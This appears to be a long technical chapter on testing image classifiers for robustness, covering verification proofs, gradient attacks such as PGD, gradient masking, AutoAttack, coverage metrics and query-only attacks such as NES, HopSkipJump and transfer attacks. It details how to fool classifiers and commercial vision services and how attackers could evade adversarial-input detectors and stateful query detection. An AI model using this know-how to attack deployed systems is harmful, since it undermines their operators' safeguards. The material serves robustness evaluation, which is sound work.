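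The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 3-SAT problems into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. It includes both safe and unsafe instances, all with known answers. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 instances correctly. SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports "safe" if it finds no violation, gave 10 correct answers and 33 wrong ones.

A tester can run similar checks before trusting a tool. One is to give the tool a few regions with known counterexamples. Another, which the 2026 entrant ACT performs automatically, is to compare values from ordinary runs of the network with the verifier's bounds. If any value falls outside them, the verifier has made a mistake.

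### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can record its reasoning so that others can confirm a proof of safety with a separate, much simpler program. They then have to trust only that program.

For branch and bound, the record lists the splits and the reason each final case has no counterexample. In the example above, the inactive case has x1 ≥ 0.2 and x2 ≥ 0.3, and a counterexample would need x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 0.3. Adding the first condition to half the second gives x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0.35, which contradicts that requirement. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the multipliers 1 and 0.5, but the checker only has to do the addition, which it can do in exact fractions. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region.

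Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022. Kaulen and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring every competitor to produce them. One obstacle is the length of the proofs.

SAT solving offers some idea of how much checking proofs affects performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology entered two versions of its solver Mallob in the 2026 SAT Competition (KIT, 2026). The ordinary version won the parallel track. The version that checked its proofs as it ran performed significantly worse overall but gave much greater confidence in its answers. It also used a different underlying solver, so checking may account for only part of the difference.

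Even a checked proof may not hold for the deployed network if the checker assumes exact arithmetic.

### When the weights are secret

All these tools need the network's weights, which a company may refuse to share. The tester may also need to keep the inputs private, for example if they are medical records. Song and colleagues built SecureCROWN to calculate CROWN's bounds without revealing the weights to the tester or the inputs to the company.

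Each side splits its private numbers into two random-looking shares and sends one to the other side. A weight of 7, for instance, might become 52 and −45. Neither share alone reveals the weight. To add two shared numbers, each side adds its own shares. Multiplication also needs random numbers that a trusted third party prepares in advance.

Comparisons are expensive in this setting, and CROWN normally has to test whether each node is active, inactive or undecided. SecureCROWN replaces these tests with a single formula for the slope of the line:

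slope = ReLU(u)/(ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001)

The slope is 0 for an inactive node, very close to 1 for an active node, and approximately u/(u − l) for an undecided node. The small constant prevents division by zero.

Song and colleagues compared SecureCROWN with ordinary CROWN on eight networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the verdicts agreed in every case. A check took from 0.1 to about 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. On the largest network, with ten layers of 200 nodes, the two sides exchanged 604 MB of data and needed 31 GB of random material prepared beforehand.

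With the company's cooperation, an outside tester could thus check DeepSafe's clusters against a secret network. But the current system is more limited than the competition tools. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and checks one wrong label at a time. It also never splits a problem into cases, so it answers only "robust" or "unknown" and cannot return a counterexample.

It also assumes that both sides follow the rules. To pass the test, a company could supply the weights of a more robust network than the one it sells, and the tester could not tell from the result. The tester also learns the exact lower bound from each check, and the privacy guarantee does not limit what someone could work out about the weights from many of these bounds.

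## Searching for failures with gradients and neuron activity

The most effective searches for counterexamples follow the network's gradient, the rate at which its scores change with each input. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

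L is the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. It is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is that probability. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε.

For a linear classifier with two labels, a step along the sign of the gradient does as much damage as any change within the same L∞ distance can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on images altered by one step with ε = 0.25. A nonlinear MNIST network mislabelled 89.4% of the images they altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

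In an L1 region, the best single step changes only the input with the steepest gradient. An example is the two-input network from the section on constraint solving, with the diamond of radius 0.5 around (1, 0). A is the correct label, and the solver found that B wins at (1, 0.5). At the centre, the sum entering node h2 is exactly 0, where software normally sets the slope of a ReLU to 0. The gradient of B's score minus A's is then (−1, −0.5), so lowering x1 looks like the best move. That step leads to (0.5, 0), where the network still correctly chooses A, which scores 0.5 to B's 0.3.

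### More steps and more starting points

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recalculates the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = P(x(t) + α · sign(gradient of L at x(t)))

Here α is the step size. If a step leaves the region, P moves the result to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this attack in detail in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, they allowed changes of up to 8 levels and took up to 20 steps of 2 levels each. The steps can total 40 levels and the region is 16 levels wide, so the search can cross it and change direction on the way.

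Taking more steps from the centre does not help with the two-input network. The gradient at (0.5, 0) is still (−1, −0.5), so each new step leaves the diamond and P returns the search to the same corner. B trails by 0.2 there and by more at every nearby point in the diamond.

A different starting point does help. At (1.1, 0.1), h2 is active and the gradient is (1, 1.5), so the search raises x2. A step of 0.5 leads to (1.1, 0.6), outside the diamond. The nearest point inside is (1, 0.5), where B wins. With steps of 0.1, the search reaches a tie after three steps, and B wins after the fourth.

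Node h2 is active in half of the diamond, and every start in that half leads to the failure. A search from one random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of ten random starts succeeds 99.9% of the time. Sampling random points alone would be much less efficient, because B wins in only 0.4% of the diamond.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on an MNIST network that they had trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.3.

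| Attack | Starting points per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| Single step | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Random restarts can lower accuracy even when extra attack steps barely do. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) report that 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator used 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

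Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. This is not guaranteed, since the two end points in the two-input network have different labels.

The same search can make a network more robust. In adversarial training, PGD alters each training image and the network learns to label the altered version correctly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a weaker attack, which changes each image in one large step, learned to handle those changes but had no robustness against PGD.

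### When the gradient is hidden

The search from (1, 0) failed even though the diamond contains a counterexample. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the network has adversarial examples but no gradient that leads to them. In the two-input network, it happened only because of where the search started. A defence can cause it throughout the input space, which makes the network look robust in PGD tests.

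Multiplying both scores by 1,000, for example, doesn't change any of the two-input network's labels. But at (1.1, 0.1), A's lead grows from 0.45 to 450, which makes B's probability about 10^−195. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero and the search never leaves its starting point.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero for almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate result.

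*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide the gradient, and an attack for each.

A defence may include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose it rounds both inputs of the two-input network to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker keeps the rounding on the forward pass but leaves it out when calculating the gradient. At (1.1, 0.1) this restores the gradient (1, 1.5), and the search again reaches the failure at (1, 0.5), a point that rounding does not change.

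Other defences add randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs. A third group passes the input through a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable so that the search bypasses the chain.

Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist attackers who have the weights, but none had a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to 0% for four of the seven. The other two defences used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 0.031.

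Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- A single step finds more adversarial examples than many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- The attack does not always succeed even when it may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
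- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

The search from the centre of the diamond shows the fourth sign, because a sample of 1,000 random points would include a failure about 98% of the time. In an image with thousands of input values, failures may fill too little of the region for random sampling to find them.

Passing all five checks does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice, particularly for defences that add random noise.

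Adapting the attack to the defence is more reliable but harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that this kind of attack cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test of robustness that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks on each input and counts the input as robust only if all four fail.

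Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the radius. In a 100-step run, the program checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if, since the last check, fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss or neither the best result nor the step size changed. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

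One of these versions uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. If the correct label scores 9 and the next two score 7 and 1, this loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged, so the trick described above no longer hides the gradient. In practice, AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong label at a time, and it tries nine such labels.

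The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and uses up to 5,000 queries per input.

The four attacks fail on different networks. The table gives accuracy under each attack, at an L∞ radius of about 0.031, for CIFAR-10 networks published by Pang, Xiao, Atzmon, Mądry and their colleagues.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
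|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have rated Pang's network the most robust of the four, although it has no robustness. On Xiao's network, Square Attack did better than every gradient attack, which is the second warning sign on the list.

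Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack also gave lower accuracies than reported for all nine randomised defences they tested.

An attack can give only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly throughout the region. A verifier can give a lower limit. For an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues, at an L∞ radius of 0.3, 93.32% of the test images are proven robust, and AutoAttack finds no misclassification for 93.96%. The true figure lies between the two, with only about 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. Unusually, the developers had trained this network so that its robustness could be proved. For most large networks,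 testers have only the upper limit.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and found an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best network labelled 93.6% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 75.28% under attack. The network by Mądry and colleagues labelled 44.04% correctly under attack.

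The best entry uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that modifies a network's activation functions after training. The same design was 78.21% accurate under 50 steps of PGD, about three points more than under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. That network has the same architecture as the MeanSparse entry, so the rankings probably differ in whether they include the later modification.

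Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel reports that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5% accuracy, 5.9 points above the most robust network. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. On average, the robust networks were 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or similar architectures.

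A score of 100% may not be a sensible target. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that AutoAttack had altered. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of these images. Their projections for larger networks and more training data also levelled off near 90%. If they are right, the best network is about 15 points short of the achievable score.

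These figures apply only to the kinds of change the leaderboard tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adapted attacks, but its protection does not extend to other kinds of change and it scales poorly to large models. A tester whose regions use L1 distance, as DeepSafe's do, should therefore run an L1 attack rather than rely on an L∞ score.

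### Neuron coverage

Gradient search does not show whether the starting inputs exercise the whole network. In software testing, developers often measure how much of the code their tests run. Pei and colleagues adapted this idea for neural networks in their testing tool DeepXplore, which aims to find test inputs that raise neuron coverage, the share of nodes whose output exceeds a chosen threshold.

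With a threshold of 0, the input (1, 0) activates only h1 in the two-input network, so coverage is 50%. The input (1.1, 0.1) activates both nodes and raises coverage to 100%. The network labels both inputs correctly, so a tester could reach full coverage without finding the failure at (1, 0.5). Coverage was still of some use, since gradient search succeeds when it starts from (1.1, 0.1).

In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) question the aim of raising coverage. They recorded the output of every node in three MNIST networks for 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. Images of the same digit activated similar nodes, and no image came close to activating every node. Low coverage may therefore mean only that the test set lacks some classes.

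*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found no correlation between coverage and fault detection. Its own experiments are consistent with those findings. They compared 23 methods, four of them based on coverage, for ranking test inputs so that the misclassified ones come early. Such a ranking is useful when the inputs are still unlabelled and a person can check only some of them.

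They score a ranking by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the misclassified inputs)/(N × M) + 1/(2N)

where N is the number of inputs and M the number misclassified. If there are ten inputs and the two misclassified ones are in positions 1 and 3, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order averages 0.5.

One coverage method repeatedly picks the input that adds the most new coverage. Across 18 combinations of dataset and type of test data, its APFD stayed between 0.493 and 0.510, no better than a random order. This is probably because a few inputs soon activate nearly every node the test set can reach, after which coverage can't be used to rank the remaining inputs.

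Ranking inputs by the total number of nodes they activate gave more varied results. The table compares this ranking with a much simpler measure, the margin between the two highest probabilities, and with DuFP, the method Li and colleagues propose.

| Test data | Most active nodes first | Smallest margin first | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.319 | 0.839 | 0.875 |
| Fashion-MNIST, half adversarial | 0.635 | 0.517 | 0.668 |
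| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.462 | 0.772 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial | 0.549 | 0.498 | 0.556 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.670 | 0.888 | 0.909 |
| SVHN, half adversarial | 0.694 | 0.504 | 0.658 |

Counting active nodes did worse than a random order on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothing), but better than every other method on the half-adversarial SVHN data. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes happen to activate nodes that ordinary images rarely activate. The margin was almost useless on these mixed sets, presumably because the network is often confident in its wrong answers.

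These experiments test how well coverage ranks existing inputs, not how well it guides the creation of new ones, which was its original purpose.

### Newer measures

DuFP compares each test input with the training data, using the values in the network's second-to-last layer. It estimates how densely the training examples of each class are packed around the input, then combines two scores:

- Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class.
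- Atypicality is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.

Suppose the layer has two nodes, the classes are equally large, and the search for a fixed number of neighbours reaches a distance of 1 in the predicted class and 2 in the rival class. Density falls with the square of the distance, so the ambiguity is 1/4. An input far from all the training data can have low ambiguity but high atypicality, and DuFP still ranks it early. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. It needs the training data and the network's internal values, while the margin needs only the network's probabilities and was usually close behind on ordinary data.

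APFD counts every misclassified input as a separate fault. If 90 of 100 misclassified images have the same cause, a ranking that puts those 90 first scores well but may reveal only one problem. Clustering the misclassified inputs and counting each cluster as one fault would correct for this if the clusters match real causes. A tester can also favour variety from the start by choosing inputs that are far apart, which requires no access to the network.

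Pu and colleagues propose the neuron coverage change rate (NCCR) to measure the robustness of the network itself. They add small random noise to an input and measure how much the nodes' outputs change. In the two-input network, moving from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1) changes h1 by 0.15 and h2 by 0.2, an L2 change of 0.25. A lower NCCR should indicate a more robust network.

They tested this on three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. On each dataset, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy under PGD and a clearly higher NCCR than the two adversarially trained networks. But those two were almost equally robust (94.20% and 93.68% on MNIST), so the experiment shows only that NCCR can separate very fragile networks from much stronger ones.

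NCCR can also change when robustness does not. If we multiply the output of h2 by 10 and divide its weight in B's score by 10, the two-input network gives the same scores for every input, but the change in the example above rises from 0.25 to 2.0. Comparing the NCCR of networks whose nodes are scaled differently could therefore be misleading.

Pu and colleagues also use NCCR to detect adversarial inputs, which tend to lie close to a boundary between classes and so are more sensitive to noise. The values for ordinary and adversarial images overlap, so they train a second classifier to separate the two, and they report nearly 100% accuracy in most of their tests. However, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten earlier detectors with adapted attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. An attacker who knew about NCCR could add a penalty for high NCCR values to the loss and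 then run PGD.

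## Searching for failures with queries alone

A tester without the weights cannot calculate a gradient, but can send inputs to the network and compare the outputs. If the network returns scores, the tester can estimate the gradient or keep any random change that brings the input closer to being misclassified. If it returns only labels, the tester can find the boundary between two labels and move along it. The tester can also train a substitute network and attack that instead.

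### Estimating the gradient from scores

In the two-input network from the section on constraint solving, the gradient search from (1, 0) moved the wrong way because software sets the slope of node h2 to 0 there. A few queries avoid this mistake. At (1, 0), B's score minus A's is −0.7. Changing one input by 0.1 gives:

| Change | Input | B − A |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x1 | (1.1, 0) | −0.6 |
| Lower x1 | (0.9, 0) | −0.6 |
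| Raise x2 | (1, 0.1) | −0.55 |
| Lower x2 | (1, −0.1) | −0.65 |

Raising x2 is the best move at this step and every later one. B gains 0.15 on A at each step, and the fifth step reaches the failure at (1, 0.5). At four queries per step, the search takes 20 queries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, use the same kind of comparison to estimate the gradient:

slope for input i ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ))/(2h)

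Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is a small step, and eᵢ means only input i changes. At (1, 0), the formula gives 0 for x1 and (−0.55 + 0.65)/0.2 = 0.5 for x2. The estimate (0, 0.5) points towards the failure, while the gradient from the software was (−1, −0.5).

The formula needs two queries for every input value. Inception-v3, a photograph classifier, has 268,203 input values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates a small random batch of values at a time, 128 in Chen and colleagues' implementation. It also starts with a coarse 32 × 32-pixel pattern, which it enlarges to the size of the image, and switches to a finer pattern when progress stalls. On the finer patterns, it concentrates on areas where earlier changes were large. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO was about as effective as a leading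 white-box attack, though slower.

Estimating a gradient with small steps requires precise scores. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, and raising x2 by that amount in the two-input network changes B − A by 0.00015. If an online service rounded its scores to two decimal places, the estimated gradient would be zero, although a step of 0.1 would still work.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the input values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n random directions u and queries the network on both sides of the current input:

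gradient ≈ (1/(2nσ)) · Σ [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] · u

Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the directions are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). For (1, 1), B − A is −0.45 on one side of the centre and −0.55 on the other. For (−1, 1), it is −0.65 and −0.75. The average of the two gradient estimates is again (0, 0.5). This saves no queries when there are only two inputs, but on an image the attacker can use far fewer directions than there are pixels, because PGD needs only a rough gradient. Ilyas and colleagues say this method needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier ways of estimating the gradient.

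They tested NES on Inception-v3 with three levels of feedback. Each attack had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, and had to stay within an L∞ distance of 0.05. The last column gives the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for one commercial image service.

| What the network returns | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
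|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

If the network returns only its top label's probability, an attacker who starts from the original image cannot see the probability of the chosen wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image that already has that label. They alternate between moving the image closer to the original and raising the label's probability. They used this method to make Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, return a label of their choice.

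When the network returns no probabilities, the attack adds random noise to the current image many times and counts how often the network still gives the wrong label. This count serves as a score, but each score takes many queries, so the attack needs far more queries than it does when probabilities are available.

### Random search

Square Attack, which AutoAttack uses as its query-based component, does not estimate a gradient. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the attack picks a square patch of the image, changes it by the maximum permitted amount and queries the network. It keeps the change if the loss improves and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

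*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that its attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best previous L∞ attack when any wrong label counted as success. Gradient masking does not affect the attack.

A defence can still mislead the search by distorting the scores. Suppose a service multiplies both scores of the two-input network by a new random positive number at each query, which leaves the labels unchanged. If the multiplier is 1 at (1, 0) and 1.5 at (1, 0.1), B − A appears to fall from −0.7 to −0.825, and the search discards a good move. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* propose defences against score-based search. In this example, the tester could repeat each query and average the answers, which takes more queries, or switch to a search that uses only labels.

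### Following the boundary with labels

Label-only attacks usually start from an input the network already mislabels, even one far from the original, and move it closer to the original. Boundary Attack, published in 2018 by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, takes random steps along the boundary between the two labels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the attack as pioneering but extremely inefficient, because nothing guides the steps.

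HopSkipJump adds a sense of direction. In the two-input network, suppose the tester starts from (2, 0), which the network labels B. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Use binary search between (2, 0) and the centre, (1, 0), to find where the label changes. Ten queries place the boundary within 0.001 of (1.7, 0).
2. Query many small random changes around this point. Average the changes, counting those that give A as negative. The result approximates the direction that leads most directly into B's side, here (1, 1.5).
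3. Take a step in that direction, for example to (1.9, 0.3).
4. Use binary search again, back towards the centre. The label now changes at about (1.467, 0.156), an L2 distance of 0.492 from the centre instead of 0.7.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. With the same step size, the next round reduces the distance to 0.419.

The search approaches the boundary point closest to the centre in L2 distance, which is about (1.215, 0.323), 0.388 from the centre. That point's L1 distance from the centre is 0.538, so it lies outside the diamond of radius 0.5. A tester who ran this search to the end could wrongly conclude that the diamond contained no failure, because the search never came near (1, 0.5).

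Other methods minimise the distance to the boundary by changing the direction of search. From the centre, the boundary is 0.7 away in the direction of x1 and 0.467 in the direction of x2. An attack called Opt searches for the direction with the shortest distance. Its successor, Sign-OPT, estimates only whether a small turn makes the distance longer or shorter. It can do this with one query, because if the network gives the wrong label at the old distance in the new direction, the boundary is closer in that direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds techniques that speed up this kind of search and can use information from a substitute network.

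*RLGPA* (2026) describes Pointwise, a simple method for testers who want to change as few input values as possible. It starts from an altered input that the network misclassifies and restores the original values one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on the task. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, the strongest score-based attacks may need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* points out that the queries in a label-only attack are also very similar to one another, so a service that stores past queries may detect the attack. An outside tester may therefore need the company's permission to avoid being blocked.

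### Borrowing failures from a substitute

Chen and colleagues describe the usual way to attack a network through a substitute. The attacker sends the target many inputs, trains the substitute on the target's outputs, and uses the substitute's gradients to find adversarial examples that may also fool the target.

An attack found on a substitute network may not transfer to the real one, even if the two differ only slightly. Suppose a tester trains a substitute for the two-input network, and the substitute gives B whenever x1 + x2 is at least 1.5. In the diamond of radius 0.5, the substitute's failures lie along the edge from (1.5, 0) to (1, 0.5). On that edge, the real network gives B only in the top fifth, where x2 is above 0.4, so an attack using (1.5, 0) would not transfer.

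*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) likewise notes that success depends on how similar the two networks are, and mentions attacking several substitutes at once as one way to improve transfer. Ilyas and colleagues observe that transfer is especially unreliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

*RobustBlack* (2024) reports that query-based attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks. It also describes attacks that combine the two, such as BASES, which attacks a group of substitute models together and uses the target's responses to adjust each one's weight. Success rates from different transfer studies are hard to compare because there was no standard benchmark before *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) proposed one.

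### Contract And Conquer

*Contract And Conquer*, by Chistyakova and Pautov, claims to guarantee that a transfer attack will succeed within a fixed number of rounds. The attack on an image x works as follows:

1. Query the target with x and a few hundred other images that resemble it. Train a small substitute on the answers.
2. Use gradients to find an adversarial example z for the substitute, within an L∞ distance δ of x.
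3. Query the target with z. If the target gives the same wrong label as the substitute, stop.
4. Otherwise, add z and the target's label for it to the training data. Restrict the next search to a smaller box around z, whose radius is t times the distance between the last two attempts. Retrain the substitute and return to step 2.

The guarantee requires three assumptions. The substitute must match the target's label on every training image, with its top probability at least 2ε above the next. In every round, its probabilities must change by at most γ per unit of L∞ distance. Every round must also produce an adversarial example for the substitute.

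Under these assumptions, successive attempts get closer together, because t is below 1. Once two of them are less than ε/γ apart, no probability can change by as much as ε between them, so the substitute must give both the same label. The later attempt is an adversarial example for the substitute, so this label is wrong. But the substitute has learned the target's label for the earlier attempt, so the target must have given the earlier one the same wrong label. This happens by round n at the latest, where

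t^(n−1) ≤ ε/(δγ)

Chistyakova and Pautov set δ to 0.125 and t to 0.99, but give no values for ε or γ. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 10, for example, the formula would give an upper bound of 253 rounds. They usually allowed 500 queries and used 300 of them for the initial training set. At one query per round, the remaining 200 would run out before the guarantee took effect.

The assumptions cannot all hold if the target is robust. The target would label every attempt correctly and the substitute would learn these labels, so eventually the substitute would either have no adversarial example left in the shrinking box or need to change faster than γ allows. A tester can notice this when it happens but cannot rule it out beforehand. Even if the target has failures elsewhere in the region, the box may shrink around an unsuccessful attempt in a part that contains none.

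In experiments on 100 images per dataset, the attack fooled every target. The table gives the ImageNet results for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B. Each cell shows the success rate and average L∞ distance.

| Attack | Feedback | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract And Conquer | Labels | 100%, 0.153 | 100%, 0.165 |
| GeoDA | Labels | 100%, 0.180 | 100%, 0.190 |
| HopSkipJump (L∞ version) | Labels | 100%, 0.361 | 100%, 0.563 |
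| Sign-OPT | Labels | 100%, 0.551 | 100%, 0.708 |
| Contract And Conquer | Scores | 100%, 0.122 | 100%, 0.144 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 98%, 0.250 | 26%, 0.250 |

The distances appear to be about twice their true size. Square Attack had a limit of 32/255, or about 0.125, but its average distance is 0.250. Contract And Conquer's average of 0.153 also exceeds its limit of 0.125. If the same error affects every row, the ranking still holds.

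The comparison favours Contract And Conquer in other ways. Square Attack always uses the full permitted change, so its average distance doesn't measure how close a failure it could find. HopSkipJump used 100 queries to find a starting point and 100 for each estimate of direction, so it could make at most four estimates. With thousands of queries, it would probably have found a much closer failure. Still, the results give a tester limited to a few hundred queries a good reason to try a substitute trained on images close to the one under test.

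### Searching by visual features

To avoid both gradients and substitutes, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska choose which pixels to change by looking for parts of the image that stand out. They find these with the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), an image-processing method that needs no neural network. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and looks for spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a strength.

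They then place a bell curve over each keypoint, as wide as the keypoint's size, and weight it by the keypoint's strength. If two keypoints have strengths of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the search chooses the stronger keypoint three times as often as the weaker one. The curves never reach zero, so any pixel could be selected. The paper prints the combined distribution as a product of the weighted curves, but it should be a sum, because a product would peak between the keypoints, where the image might have no features.

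Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game between two players. Player I chooses a keypoint, and Player II chooses pixels near it and decides whether to raise or lower them. The game ends when the network gives a wrong label or the image leaves the permitted region. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original image, so a failure after four changes earns 0.25.

Player I always tries to find the closest failure. Player II can cooperate, oppose player I, or choose pixels at random. If player II cooperates, perfect play finds the smallest change that causes a failure. In the experiments, player II cooperated and changed one pixel per turn, setting it to its highest or lowest value.

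The number of possible games is far too large to try them all. Wicker and colleagues estimate it at around 1,000^20, or 10^60, even for the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves in more depth:

1. Start from the current image and follow moves already in the tree, balancing those with high average rewards against those the search has rarely tried.
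2. At the end of that path, add the possible next moves to the tree.
3. From each new position, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Pass the reward back to every position on the path and update the averages.
5. After a set time, make the move with the highest average reward and continue from there.

If the search explored the whole tree, it would find the best sequence of moves. In practice, it stops after a time limit or when the best result has not improved for a while.

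### Results on digits, photographs and traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues ran the search for up to one minute on each of 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared the number of changes with published figures for two white-box attacks: an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner, and two versions of JSMA, which uses gradients to rank the input values by influence.

| Attack | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
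|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Weights | 8.5 | 5.8 pixels |
| Feature-guided search | Queries | 14.1 | 9 values |
| JSMA, two versions | Weights | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 values |

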